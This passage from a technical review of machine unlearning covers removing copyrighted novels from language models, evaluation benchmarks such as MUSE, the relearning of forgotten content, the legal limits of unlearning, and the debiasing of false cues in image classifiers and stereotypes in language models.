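The researchers set α to 5. Suppose the original model scores "Ron" at 10 and "her" at 7, and the reinforced copy scores them at 11 and 7. The generic score for "Ron" is 10 − 5 × 1 = 5, while "her" stays at 7, so "her" becomes the new target.

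The formula fails where the original model already scores a name so highly that further training hardly raises the score. The researchers therefore had OpenAI's GPT-4 list about 1,500 distinctive expressions with generic replacements, such as "Mystic Academy" for Hogwarts and "Skyball" for Quidditch. They ran the altered passages through the original model and recorded its predictions. They then fine-tuned the model, training it for roughly 150 more steps to make those generic predictions when given the real text.

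"Who's Harry Potter?" tested unlearning with 300 prompts based on the novels, using GPT-4 to grade the model's completions for familiarity with the books. Details unique to the books counted five times as much as general references to wizardry. The familiarity score fell from 0.290 to 0.007 after unlearning, and when asked who Harry Potter was, the new model described a British actor, writer and director. Results on seven standard tests of reasoning and general knowledge dropped by less than three percentage points.

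The model still leaked a few details, including Hogwarts in a list of fictional schools and the wizards' insult "Mudblood". Eldan and Russinovich thought a person could pick up as much from Wikipedia. They also warned that their prompts might miss leaks that more determined attempts could find, and they published the model so that others could try.

### What other people found in the model

*The Boy Who Survived* (2024) reports that fewer than a dozen trials were enough to get repeated mentions of Harry Potter from a model fine-tuned to forget the novels. Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, tested the model more systematically. They found some real forgetting by the original measure, familiarity, and it carried over to prompts in Spanish and Russian. But a completion scores high on familiarity only if it contains Harry Potter vocabulary,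 which the fine-tuning had discouraged. On short trivia questions about the novels, the "unlearned" model did slightly better than the original model.

Lynch and colleagues also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read answers from the model's internal activity. For easy questions, the probes were as accurate as they were on the original Llama. Much of the content was therefore still in the weights, and the method had mainly suppressed it. The method had also weakened the model's knowledge of English mythology and of how the Harry Potter films were made, which it was not meant to affect.

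Some of the model's new answers were false. In examples from *The Frontier of Data Erasure* (2024), it denied that there was a book series called "Harry Potter" and attributed *Harry Potter and the Chamber of Secrets* to Chris Moriarty. Such answers would be unlikely to satisfy an author who had complained about unauthorised copying.

### The six criteria of MUSE

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) replaced the single familiarity score with six criteria. The first three concern the owner of the text and the other three the company that runs the model.

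- Verbatim memory: the tester supplies the opening of a passage and scores the overlap between the model's continuation and the real one, from 0 to 100.
- Knowledge memory: the tester asks questions about the text, such as what Aunt Petunia tells her son, and scores the answers in the same way.
- Privacy leakage: the tester runs a membership inference attack on the text.
- Utility: the model answers questions about related text that it should retain, in this case a fan-written wiki about Harry Potter.
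- Scalability: the tester checks how utility changes as the forget set grows.
- Sustainability: the tester checks how utility holds up when removal requests arrive one after another.

The leakage score compares the attack's success on the unlearned model with its success on a retrained one:

leakage = (AUC of unlearned model − AUC of retrained model) ÷ AUC of retrained model

The AUC runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the attack separates the forgotten text from text that was not in the training data. At 0.5 the attack does no better than chance. In MUSE, a value near 0 means that the forgotten text is still more predictable to the model than unseen text, and a value near 1 means that it is less predictable. If the retrained model has an AUC of 0.5 and the unlearned one has 0.2, the leakage is −60 per cent.

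To get a retrained model at reasonable cost, Lee and colleagues started from a language model that had not trained on the novels. They trained one copy on the novels and the fan wiki, and another on the wiki alone. The comparison is clean, but the first copy learned the novels all at once, after its main training. A commercial model learns them during its main training, mixed with other text and probably more than once, so forgetting may well be easier in MUSE than in practice.

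The table below gives the main results for the novels. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is the more stable alternative to gradient ascent. Its loss on a passage is (2/β) × log(1 + r^β), where r is the passage's probability in the new model divided by its probability in the original, and β is a setting. As r shrinks, the loss flattens out and training lowers the passage's probability less and less, whereas gradient ascent keeps pushing it down. The version in the table also penalises changes in the model's predictions on the retain set. The last row comes from *RA²* (October 2026), which introduces retain-anchored attraction.

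| Model | Verbatim memory | Knowledge memory | Utility | Privacy leakage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 59.4 | 66.9 | −57.5 |
| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 | 28.9 | 74.5 | 0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 0 | −25.0 |
| NPO with retain-set penalty | 17.0 | 25.0 | 44.6 | −43.5 |
| Harry Potter method, as adapted for MUSE | 18.0 | 55.7 | 63.6 | +56.5 |
| Retain-anchored attraction | 12.9 | 26.3 | 56.6 | −58.2 |

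A good method should score close to the retrained model, which is well above zero on both verbatim and knowledge memory. Gradient ascent scores zero because it wrecks the model. MUSE applies the Harry Potter method as a correction to the model's next-token scores during generation, which stops most of the recitation and leaves nearly all the knowledge. Retain-anchored attraction comes close to the retrained model on both kinds of memory but lowers utility by about ten points. Its leakage is no better than the original model's, so an outsider could still detect that the novels had been in the training data. That matters for a privacy complaint, though it might help an author trying to prove copying.

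In the 2024 tests, only gradient ascent on a set of BBC news articles came near zero leakage, and there too it destroyed the model's utility. In further tests on the news articles, utility fell as the forget set grew from 0.8 to 3.3 million tokens, and it tended to fall further with each of four successive removal requests. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports similar damage when existing methods removed several Harry Potter books in sequence. The damage accumulates because the books share characters and plot, so removing one affects how the model handles the others. The paper proposes a method that reduces this damage.

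### How far to trust the recent scores

Nominally identical methods can score very differently. NPO with the retain-set penalty left a verbatim score of 17.0 on the novels in the 2024 tests but 54.4 in those of *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026), probably because the settings differed. MUSE also has only 100 evaluation samples for the novels, to which *CALIBURN* (2026) adds 400. If every answer were either right or wrong, a score of 30 on 100 questions would have a margin of error of about nine points either way, which is larger than many of the gaps between competing methods. With 500 questions, the margin would be about four.

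Researchers also disagree about what a good score is. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) counts it as a success that its method can forget more than the retrained model does, which is overshooting by the usual standard. *Replay What Matters* (2026) grades models partly on how naturally they refuse to discuss the Harry Potter novels, and finds forgetting relatively easy, but a model that refuses may still contain the text of the novels.

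Most of these tests use models of about seven or eight billion parameters, often Llama 2, which dates from 2023. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) tested models of up to 32 billion parameters, which is still modest, and examined the models' internals as well as their answers. It measured how sensitive a model's loss on a given text was to each weight, and how much unlearning changed that pattern. When NPO removed the novels from an eight-billion-parameter Llama, the pattern shifted by 13.29 per cent for the novels and 0.03 per cent for related text that the model was supposed to keep.

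NPO looked less precise when it was used to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security, shifting the pattern by 6.06 per cent for the target and 12.24 per cent for neighbouring material. The precision of the same method on the same model can therefore depend on the content, and the novels, with their invented names, may be an unusually easy target. Eldan and Russinovich had anticipated this, doubting that their own technique would work on textbooks. Ataee and Triantafillou add that a large shift does not prove that the knowledge has gone, since suppression also changes the weights.

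### Forgotten content that returns

Further training can bring back what a model seemed to have forgotten. Lynch and colleagues trained the 2023 Harry Potter model on a modest sample of the novels and found that its familiarity score came close to the original model's.

Ataee and Triantafillou saw the same effect with hazardous knowledge. Five unlearning methods had changed the model substantially without badly damaging it, and after limited further training those models regained 6 to 30 percentage points of accuracy on the forgotten material. The remaining models regained almost nothing; some had barely changed, and others were too badly damaged to recover. A model's failure to relearn is therefore weak evidence of removal unless the model still works well in other respects.

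This is a serious problem for models whose weights are public, because anyone can download one and train it further. A company could also accidentally undo its own unlearning in a later update.

Asking a model ordinary questions cannot show whether unlearning has removed content or only suppressed it, so researchers are looking for signs inside the model. In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) compared a model's internal state on reading a question about a named subject with its state on reading the same question without the name. In all ten models they examined, the differences pointed in a consistent direction for Harry Potter but scattered for authors invented for a test. After unlearning, their measures were moderately correlated with how easily the content could be recovered, but whether the correlation was positive or negative depended on the kind of recovery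 attempt. The measures may help identify doubtful cases, but they cannot yet be used to certify that a book's content has been removed.

### Why a book's influence is hard to bound

The retrained model in MUSE scored 28.9 on questions about novels it had never trained on. Its training data included the fan wiki, which covers the same characters and events. A commercial model's training data contains many more such sources, including reviews, study guides, plot summaries, quotations and pirated copies under other file names. Perfectly untraining the listed files would leave all of these in place, so the model could still describe the book and perhaps recite its most quoted passages.

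Removing every trace of a text requires deciding what counts as a trace. In *The Erasure Illusion*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) found that standard measures could indicate that a model had forgotten a novel even when it showed no notable forgetting of fan fiction derived from that novel. To test this more generally, they generated new text for each forget set that the model rated as more probable after training on that set, and altered it to be as unlike the original wording as possible. They applied two unlearning methods to three models and compared seven common measures on the original and derived text. The results were inconsistent in 61.1 per cent of cases, usually because the derived text appeared less forgotten.

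Whether this is a failure depends on the aim. A model retrained without the novel might also handle the fan fiction well, because it could have learned the story from other texts. An author who wants a model to lose all knowledge of the fictional world is asking for behaviour unlearning, whose target can't be defined by a list of files.

United States copyright law protects original expression but not facts or ideas, as Bogen and colleagues explain. A model does not infringe merely because it can answer a question about who Harry Potter's friends are, so the knowledge test in MUSE is in one respect stricter than the law. But MUSE is also too lenient, because a text can infringe without repeating a single sentence. Scharrenberg and Sun (2026), in *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, argue that European law can also protect an author's choices of narrative voice, character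 and plot structure.

In one study, researchers trained small Llama models on translated historical Dutch literature, applied negative preference optimization (NPO), an unlearning method, and had another language model judge how closely the output resembled the originals. Unlearning reduced the resemblance substantially but left detectable traces of style. Some of those traces may have come from elsewhere, because the models' output had somewhat resembled the books even before the models were trained on them. Legal experts have not yet checked whether the automated scores match what a court would call infringement.

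### Five mismatches with law and policy

Bogen and colleagues, a group of computer scientists and legal scholars, describe five mismatches between what unlearning methods do and what people want from them.

- Suppressing output does not remove training data. A filter that stops a system from showing Spiderman leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it would probably not satisfy a law that required removal. To recognise Spiderman, the filter itself may need training on pictures of him.
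- Removing training data does not reliably suppress output. The developers of the image generator CommonCanvas used only pictures under Creative Commons licences, yet it can draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse, because some of the pictures were personal photographs from places such as Disney World.
- A model is different from its outputs, which also depend on what the user types. A developer might retrain a model without one person's records, and a user who enters her address and other personal details could still get a correct guess about her health, based on similar people in the data.
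- An output is different from the use someone makes of it. A person who generates a picture of Mickey Mouse and keeps it private is unlikely to face liability, but publishing the same picture could infringe. No change to the weights can control that choice.
- Unlearning has side effects. A model that can no longer produce anything resembling Spiderman may also lose lawful parodies and other superheroes in similar colours.

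They also warn against using retraining in court to test whether a work caused a resemblance. Suppose an artist sues, and the developer retrains the model without the artist's work and shows that it still produces similar pictures. This does not prove independent creation, which is a defence to infringement, because the remaining data may contain other copies or imitations of the work. If the retrained model stops producing similar pictures, that is also inconclusive, because training is partly random.

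Bogen and colleagues still see some limited uses for unlearning. Removing data before retraining makes sense when the data itself is illegal to hold, or when a person objects to its use whatever the model produces. In many other disputes, they think, the parties mainly care about the system's output, so suppression may be good enough, especially when combined with filters and rules for users. They suggest that judges and regulators ask whether a developer made reasonable efforts, without demanding perfect results. Publishers of open weights have a harder task because they cannot make other people keep a filter switched on.

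### Whether a model contains a work

If a model's weights count as a copy of a book, filtering the model's output leaves the infringing copy in place. In November 2025, two courts reached different conclusions on whether weights count as a copy.

GEMA, the German music-rights society, sued OpenAI in the Munich Regional Court over song lyrics. According to Scharrenberg and Sun, the court held that lyrics memorised in a model's weights are a reproduction under copyright law, even if they exist there only as probability values. It found that the European exception for text and data mining did not cover such memorisation. It held OpenAI responsible, rather than the users who typed the prompts, because OpenAI controlled the model's design and training data. The judgment came from a court of first instance, and Scharrenberg and Sun describe it as preliminary.

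The High Court in London had ruled a week earlier in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, a case about the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty had dropped its claim about the training, which took place outside Britain, and argued that the model was an "infringing copy" brought into the country. The judge rejected this because the model's weights did not store or reproduce Getty's pictures. In December 2025 she gave Getty permission to appeal on the point.

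The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the Munich case concerned lyrics that the model could recite, while the London judge found that the model before her held no copies. But they have different consequences for unlearning. Under the Munich court's reasoning, a developer has to remove memorised text from the weights, which the Harry Potter experiments show is hard to do and to prove. A model that has learned from pictures without storing them needs no such repair under the London court's reasoning, and a claimant would have to base a claim on the training or the outputs.

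The largest American settlement over copyrighted text in language models did not require the developer to delete, retrain or unlearn any model, unlike the FTC's orders over face recognition. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a federal judge held in June 2025 that training on books was fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion and to destroy the files it had downloaded from two pirate libraries, along with any copies of those files.

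## Unlearning a false cue in an image classifier

A classifier can learn a false cue even when every label is correct and the developer was entitled to use the pictures. In *Association Restoration Test*, Lu and Ji (2026) trained a network to tell waterbirds from landbirds on Waterbirds, a standard research dataset. The training set had 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. A model that used only the background would classify 95 per cent of these pictures correctly. On the worst of the four groups, the trained network's accuracy was 11.8 per cent, far below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

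### How the cue gets in

Training lowers the average loss, and any feature that correlates with the label helps to lower it, even if it is unrelated to the bird. Water is also easier to detect than the shape of a beak. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Learn, Yet Hard to Forget*, trained networks on data in which 99.5 per cent of the pictures followed the cue, and found that the networks fitted those pictures before the exceptions. In Waterbirds only 240 pictures go against the cue, and a large network can memorise them.

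Cues can also be personal characteristics. CelebA, a large collection of celebrity photographs, has many blond women and few blond men, so a model trained to recognise blond hair also learns to use signs that the person is a woman.

The bias comes from the proportions of the groups, not from bad examples among the 1,057 waterbirds on water, so deleting any one picture changes almost nothing. The developer therefore has to choose a forget set. Cutting every group down to 56 pictures would balance the data but discard 95 per cent of it. Deleting all the waterbirds on water would leave only landbirds in the pictures with water, which would teach the model that water indicates a landbird. *Soft Weighted Machine Unlearning*, a 2025 paper on debiasing, describes a third approach, using influence functions to estimate which examples contribute most to the bias.

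The usual standard of comparison, a model retrained from scratch on the retain set, doesn't fit well either, because that model is fair only if the retain set is balanced. A better standard is a model trained on balanced data or with an established debiasing method. Few of the unlearning studies compare against both kinds of model.

### Fast Model Debias

The best-known attempt is by Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Model Debias with Machine Unlearning*. Their method starts by measuring the bias with pairs of examples that differ only in the cue:

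bias = average over all pairs of | p(example) − p(example with the cue changed) |

where p is the probability that the model gives to a class. If a model is 90 per cent sure that a woman is blond and 50 per cent sure about a matching man, that pair contributes 0.4. The average runs from 0 to 1.

Good pairs are easy to make for coloured digits, because a program can repaint a 3 without changing its shape. For census records, the researchers switched only the entry for sex or race. For faces, they had to make approximate pairs by matching photographs of different people who had the same hair colour, the opposite sex and as many other features in common as possible.

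The method then estimates how much each training example feeds the bias:

effect of example z on bias ≈ −(gradient of bias) × H⁻¹ × (gradient of loss on z)

H is the curvature of the loss. The last two factors are the ordinary influence function, which estimates the shift in the weights, and the first factor converts that shift into a change in bias. A positive result marks z as harmful. One test used a simple classifier for the digits 3 and 8, with colours that matched the digit in 95 per cent of the training pictures. The most harmful examples were all ordinary pictures with the usual colour, and the most helpful came from the other 5 per cent.

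Finally, the method updates the weights θ:

new θ = θ + Σ H⁻¹ × (gradient of loss on example − gradient of loss on its counterfactual)

The counterfactual is the same example with the cue changed, and the sum runs over all the pairs. Suppose a model scores a picture as 0.4 × shape + 0.6 × colour, where each feature is +1 or −1 and the correct score is 1. With the usual colour, the score is 1, so the gradient of a squared-error loss is zero. With the colour changed, the score is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, and the gradient is −1.2 for the shape weight and +1.2 for the colour weight. If we leave out H and subtract half the gradient, the shape weight becomes 1.0 and the colour weight becomes 0, so the score no longer depends on colour.

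In this example, the correction comes entirely from the counterfactual, because the model already fitted the original picture. Real cases are probably similar, since a trained model fits most pictures that follow the cue. So although the method uses the mathematics of unlearning, much of its effect may come from teaching the model something new.

The pairs can come from the training set or from a small outside set. With outside pairs, the developer needs neither the training data nor the ranking, and there is no forget set. On the simple digit task, correcting harmful training examples with counterfactuals raised accuracy from 65.2 to 91.2 per cent in about 40 seconds. Using outside pairs raised it to 90.4 per cent in 0.06 seconds.

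The table gives the main results with outside pairs. For deep networks, the researchers changed only the last layer. The worst group is the one on which the cue misleads the model most.

| Task (cue) | Accuracy, % | Worst-group accuracy, % | Bias | Repair time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 99.5% following the cue (colour) | 38.6 → 71.7 | – | 0.586 → 0.303 | 59 s |
| Digits, 95% following the cue (colour) | 77.6 → 89.3 | – | 0.259 → 0.119 | 56 s |
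| Blond hair (sex) | 94.9 → 93.4 | 47.4 → 87.2 | 0.421 → 0.072 | 191 s |
| "Attractive" label (sex) | 77.4 → 81.0 | 40.6 → 68.2 | 0.370 → 0.127 | 187 s |
| Income above $50,000 (sex) | 85.4 → 81.9 | – | 0.020 → 0.001 | 2.5 s |

Chen and colleagues compared these results with those of ordinary debiasing methods, most of which train a fairer model from the start. On hair colour, the other methods took about 7 to 19 hours, and the best reached 84.4 per cent on the worst group. The difference in time matters mainly to a developer who already has a biased model, because the 191 seconds do not include training it.

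The advantage is less clear on income. Four of the seven other methods kept more accuracy when the cue was sex, though they left more of the measured bias. The bias measure is also narrow. It switches the entry for sex but leaves occupation and marital status unchanged, so a model could still disadvantage women through those and score close to zero. The repair also uses the same kind of pairs as the measurement, so a low bias score is partly to be expected, and the worst-group accuracy on faces is better evidence.

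The study shows that the method takes little compute and is competitive with the debiasing methods of its time. Because the study did not include retraining on balanced data, it does not show how much of the achievable improvement the method delivers. The method also requires someone to know what the cue is and to label examples for it.

### Gradient ascent and SCRUB on birds, objects and faces

In *Bias-Aware Machine Unlearning*, Aylapuram, Elluru and Agarwal (2025) tested general-purpose unlearning methods, gradient ascent and the teacher-student method SCRUB, on three kinds of bias. They also tested Fast Model Debias on two of the tasks. They compared the results with retraining without the forget set, but did not include balanced retraining or any established debiasing method other than Fast Model Debias.

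In the bird pictures, the false cue was distance, because some species appear mostly in distant shots. The forget set contained all the distant birds, and low accuracy on them counted as success. But a fair classifier should recognise distant birds as well as near ones. Retraining without the distant birds cut accuracy on them from 80.7 to 17.7 per cent, and overall test accuracy from 78.7 to 63.0 per cent. Gradient ascent gave a similar overall accuracy of 64.4 per cent, while SCRUB reduced it to 45.7 per cent. These are reasonable attempts at untraining, but they make the bird classifier worse.

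For the objects, the researchers added a red square to half the training pictures of birds in CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and put these in the forget set. This is a better choice because many ordinary birds remain outside it. Retraining reduced the demographic parity gap, the difference between groups in how often the model gives a certain answer, by 83 per cent. SCRUB reduced it by 22 per cent, while gradient ascent increased it by 9 per cent and Fast Model Debias by 35 per cent. According to the researchers, Fast Model Debias widened the gap because its counterfactuals only ever removed the square, which made the absence of a square a new cue.

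The third task was to recognise smiles in CelebA, where far more of the smiling people are women. The abstract reports an improvement in demographic parity of up to 97.37 per cent on these faces, with "minimal accuracy loss". Gradient ascent reduced the parity gap by that much, but test accuracy fell from 94.2 to 50.9 per cent. That is about as good as guessing in a task with two answers, and a model that guesses will treat men and women alike. The study's combined score for fairness, accuracy, privacy and speed nevertheless ranked gradient ascent first. SCRUB kept accuracy at 91.0 per cent and reduced the parity gap by 58 per cent, but the gap in error rates between the sexes grew by 71 per cent.

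Retraining without the forget set widened the parity gap on faces by 30 per cent. An unlearning method that matched the retrained model perfectly would therefore have increased this form of bias. SCRUB's teacher in these experiments was a model retrained on the retain set, so using SCRUB took more computation than retraining alone.

### Editing a single weight

Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization*, change only one weight per class. They treat the cue as a hidden class, copy the model, and train only the last layer of the copy to recognise the cue, for example to tell water from land. They score each weight in that layer by how strongly and exclusively it helps recognise the cue, then edit the best-scoring weight in the original model.

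If w is the weight of that connection and S is the sum of the squares of all the weights for the class, the full edit replaces w with

−(S − w² + 1) / w

This puts the new decision boundary at right angles to the old one. If a class has the weights 2, 1 and 1, and the cue's weight is 2, then S is 6 and the cue's new weight is −(6 − 4 + 1)/2 = −1.5. The full edit is usually too strong, so the developer applies only part of it, searching for the point where the worst group has improved as much as it can without another group becoming the worst.

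On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 75.3 to 93.2 per cent, slightly above the best of the ten debiasing methods in the comparison. On a test with cats and dogs it rose from 62.1 to 78.3 per cent, level with the best method. For blond hair in CelebA it rose from 48.8 to 84.9 per cent, while the best method reached 91.0. The starting figure on Waterbirds is much higher than Lu and Ji's, so the two studies' results are not directly comparable. Hakemi and colleagues did not compare their edit with retraining on balanced data either. Finding the right strength for the edit seems to require some group labels, since the search depends on each group's accuracy, although they count the method as needing none.

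### What a one-weight repair says about the spread

The formula suggests that the edit can correct a bias spread across many weights without removing it, so this does not show that the bias was in one weight. A class in the last layer of ResNet-50, the network used here, has 2,048 weights. If each were 0.05, S would be 5.12 and the full edit would change one of them from 0.05 to about −122. Going 1 per cent of the way would change it to −1.17, more than twenty times the magnitude of the other weights. A weight that large can outweigh the combined effect of many small ones, which remain as they were.

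The last layer is a convenient place to do this because the earlier layers have already turned the picture into a list of features. Hakemi and colleagues cite a finding by Kirichenko and colleagues that biased networks usually learn the proper features too, but give them too little weight. A repair then only has to change how the last layer combines the features. In one test in Fast Model Debias, changing only the last layer's weights, about 1,000 of them, raised accuracy on coloured digits from 51.3 to 71.2 per cent. Changing two layers gave 74.2 per cent, but changing three gave only 61.5, and both left slightly more bias than the one-layer repair.

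A single weight is less effective where the cue and the proper features overlap. The researchers suggest that this explains the weaker result on CelebA, where the features for sex and hair colour overlap more. In another test, they removed single digits from a classifier that sorted digits into odd and even. The edit worked for every digit except 3, which they think shares nearly all its features with 8.

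Kwon and colleagues found the same overlap when they used gradient ascent to make a network forget a whole class, such as waterbirds, rather than a false cue. The network tended to forget the background first, and its accuracy on some of the birds it was meant to forget went up.

Lu and Ji tested whether a model can still use a cue after a repair. Unlike the other studies, theirs compares unlearning with both balanced retraining and ordinary debiasing. They adapted several unlearning methods to make the cue harder to read from the network's features. Within each class, they found the direction in the features that separates one background from the other. They tripled each picture's deviation from the class average along that direction and passed the result to the unchanged last layer. If the model has stopped using the cue, this should have little effect on its predictions.

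The table shows worst-group accuracy before and after this amplification. In the dog pictures, the task is to tell small dogs from big ones, and the cue is whether the dog is indoors. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) is an ordinary debiasing method that retrains only the last layer.

| Method | Waterbirds | Blond hair | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 11.8 → 4.5 | 36.7 → 13.9 | 33.4 → 2.0 |
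| Retraining on balanced data | 50.3 → 47.3 | 80.6 → 77.9 | 77.4 → 75.2 |
| DFR | 81.3 → 72.1 | 81.7 → 57.2 | 86.0 → 74.6 |
| Gradient ascent, adapted | 38.9 → 10.7 | 81.8 → 46.1 | 70.6 → 34.4 |
| SCRUB, adapted | 28.3 → 8.4 | 57.2 → 24.4 | 55.8 → 10.0 |
| Selective synaptic dampening, adapted | 36.8 → 16.7 | 81.1 → 33.3 | 64.6 → 43.6 |

On blond hair, two of these unlearning methods look as good as balanced retraining until amplification brings the cue back. On Waterbirds and the dogs, they are worse from the start. DFR has higher initial accuracy than balanced retraining on all three, so balanced retraining is not the best possible result, perhaps because balancing leaves so few examples of the rare groups. But balanced retraining is the only method in the table that amplification barely affects. Amplifying random directions had almost no effect, so the amplification was not simply damaging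 the models.

The models still encoded the background after debiasing and unlearning. A simple classifier could predict the background from the features within each class of bird with 85.0 per cent accuracy after ordinary training, and 84.6 per cent on average after the debiasing and unlearning methods. Lu and Ji did not test Fast Model Debias or the single-weight edit, but both methods change only the last layer, so the earlier layers must still be computing the cue. That may not matter while the model does one job, but it could if a developer later reuses those layers for another task and trains a new last layer on skewed data.

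### When deletion creates a bias

Deletion can also create a false cue. Suppose a dataset has 100 pictures of rabbits, half on grass and half indoors, and the owners of 40 indoor pictures withdraw their consent. Of the 60 pictures that remain, 50 are on grass, which makes grass a useful sign of a rabbit. Retraining from scratch does not prevent this, because the new model learns from the same unbalanced set of pictures.

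*Debiasing Machine Unlearning with Counterfactual Examples* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem and two others. If most deletions come from one class, the model becomes biased towards the classes that remain common, and labels an ambiguous picture of a squirrel as a mouse. The unlearning method can also add bias when it trains the model to give wrong answers on the forget set. The researchers retrained a network without any rabbit pictures and found that it labelled 82 per cent of rabbits as hamsters, mice or squirrels. A method that instead trains the model to label rabbits as eagles makes it rely on features the two animals share, which can make it less accurate on other animals.

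To test uneven deletion, they removed 60 per cent of the rabbit images from the training data. The model then misclassified 72 per cent of the remaining rabbit images after SCRUB, compared with 33 per cent after their own method.

They ran a similar test on census records, in which 30 per cent of the women asked for their records to be deleted. They divided the rate at which the model predicted a high income for women by the rate for men, so a score of 1 means equal rates. The original model, which they had trained to be unbiased, scored 0.93. SCRUB lowered the score to 0.76 and their method lowered it to 0.85, while a model retrained with a correction for bias scored 0.89. Accuracy on the remaining records was 72 per cent with SCRUB, 74 per cent with their method and 76 per cent with retraining.

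For each picture in the retain set, the method roughly separates the object from the background and blends in an average of many backgrounds, along with a little of the average appearance of similar classes. The student model learns to match the original model's answers on these blends, so relying on grass doesn't help it. For each picture in the forget set, the method builds a counterfactual by replacing just enough of the rabbit with parts of a similar animal to change the model's answer. It then trains the student to treat the rabbit like that counterfactual. The rabbit ends up grouped with mice or hamsters, much as it would after retraining.

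Another option is to include fairness in the unlearning objective. *Fair Machine Unlearning*, published in 2023, does this for simple models and reports accuracy within about 1.2 percentage points of ordinary retraining when the deletions are random. In Chen, Wang and colleagues' census test, which used a small neural network, the same approach reduced bias but lowered accuracy considerably.

Removing a whole group can shift errors onto similar groups. In *Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning*, Haruna, Dauda and colleagues (2026) worked with CLIP, a model that matches pictures to captions, and made it unable to answer "young woman" when sorting faces by age and sex. It then labelled most of the young women "old women" rather than "young men", because CLIP represents people of the same sex as more alike than people of the same age. The gap in accuracy between the best and worst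 groups grew from 73 to 97 percentage points. This is an extreme case, since the researchers edited the captions rather than the model's training, and the model had to give every young woman's face one of the remaining, incorrect labels.

In practice, the seriousness of the danger depends on who asks for deletion. *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair*, an early test from 2023, found no clear effect on fairness when deletions were spread evenly across groups. When they were uneven, SISA gave fairer results if the developer considered each group's likelihood of requesting deletion when dividing the data into shards. To do this, the developer has to predict fairly well, before training, who will later want their data removed.

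## Unlearning stereotypes in language models

A researcher can count how many waterbirds appear on land in the image datasets, but nobody can make such a count for the text used to train a language model. A model that expects a secretary to be a woman probably learned this from a vast number of ordinary sentences, most of them true and harmless on their own. *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification* (Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that finds mentions of demographic groups in Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages, and classifies how favourably the text describes them. Such a tool can flag insults, but a model can also learn a stereotype from sentences that insult nobody, such as "the secretary put on her coat".

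Researchers write or borrow test sentences that display a stereotype and use them as the forget set for behaviour unlearning. They cannot compare the unlearned model with a retrained one, because nobody has a large body of text free of stereotypes to train it on, so they rely on benchmark scores.

### How researchers score a stereotype

Two common benchmarks, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, test language models for stereotypes using pairs of sentences, one of which is stereotyped. For example, a pair might continue a story about a man and a woman who are late for a meeting with "The secretary was the woman" or "The secretary was the man", when nothing in the story favours either. The stereotype score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, and 50 counts as neutral.

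A broken model that picks at random would also score 50. StereoSet therefore adds a nonsense sentence to each pair and computes a language score, the percentage of cases in which the model prefers at least one of the sensible sentences to the nonsense. It combines the two:

combined score = language score × min(stereotype score, 100 − stereotype score) / 50

A model with a language score of 90 and a stereotype score of 60 gets 90 × 40/50 = 72.

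The stereotype score ignores how strongly the model prefers a sentence, and opposite errors cancel out. A model that gives a 99 per cent probability to secretaries being women and the same probability to nurses being men would score 50 on those two pairs. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), who used StereoSet in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, relay complaints about the spelling and grammar of its sentences and about items that don't reflect a harmful bias.

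### Comparing gradients

*Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models through Unlearning* (Dige, Singh and colleagues, 2024) compared two methods on Meta's LLaMA-2 and three sizes of its older OPT model. The first, partitioned contrastive gradient unlearning, came from Yu and colleagues' earlier work on gender bias. It divides the model's weights into rows and computes two gradients for each row, one for making "the woman" more likely and one for making "the man" more likely. It then measures the gradients' cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

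Suppose one row has the gradient (2, 1) for both answers. The similarity is 1, so this row probably helps with any sensible ending, and the method leaves it unchanged. Another row has the gradient (2, 1) for "the woman" and (−2, −1) for "the man". Its similarity is −1, so the method changes the row to make "the woman" less likely. With a step size of 0.1, it subtracts (0.2, 0.1) from the row.

The two answers must differ by a single token, but LLaMA-2 splits "woman" into two tokens and keeps "man" as one, so the researchers labelled the answers A and B and compared the gradients for the letters.

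### Subtracting a bias

The second method uses task vectors, which Ilharco and colleagues introduced in 2022. The developer first makes the model worse by fine-tuning it on biased text, including sentences like "The secretary was the woman". The task vector is the resulting change in every weight, and the developer subtracts part of it from the original model:

new weights = original weights − λ × (biased weights − original weights)

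If fine-tuning moves one weight from 0.50 to 0.53 and λ is 0.6, the new weight is 0.50 − 0.6 × 0.03 = 0.482.

The method finds the correction for a diffuse effect on the assumption that extra training on biased text pushes the weights in roughly the same direction as the original training did. Dige and colleagues used 4,229 stereotyped sentences from StereoSet and 10,643 abusive online comments.

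The table gives their results for the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| | Original | Gradient comparison | Task vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotype score (CrowS-Pairs) | 66.7 | 61.3 | 58.8 |
| Perplexity | 8.79 | 10.80 | 8.89 |
| Trivia questions correct, % | 62.0 | 49.0 | 61.8 |
| Common-sense questions correct, % | 59.2 | 58.3 | 57.1 |

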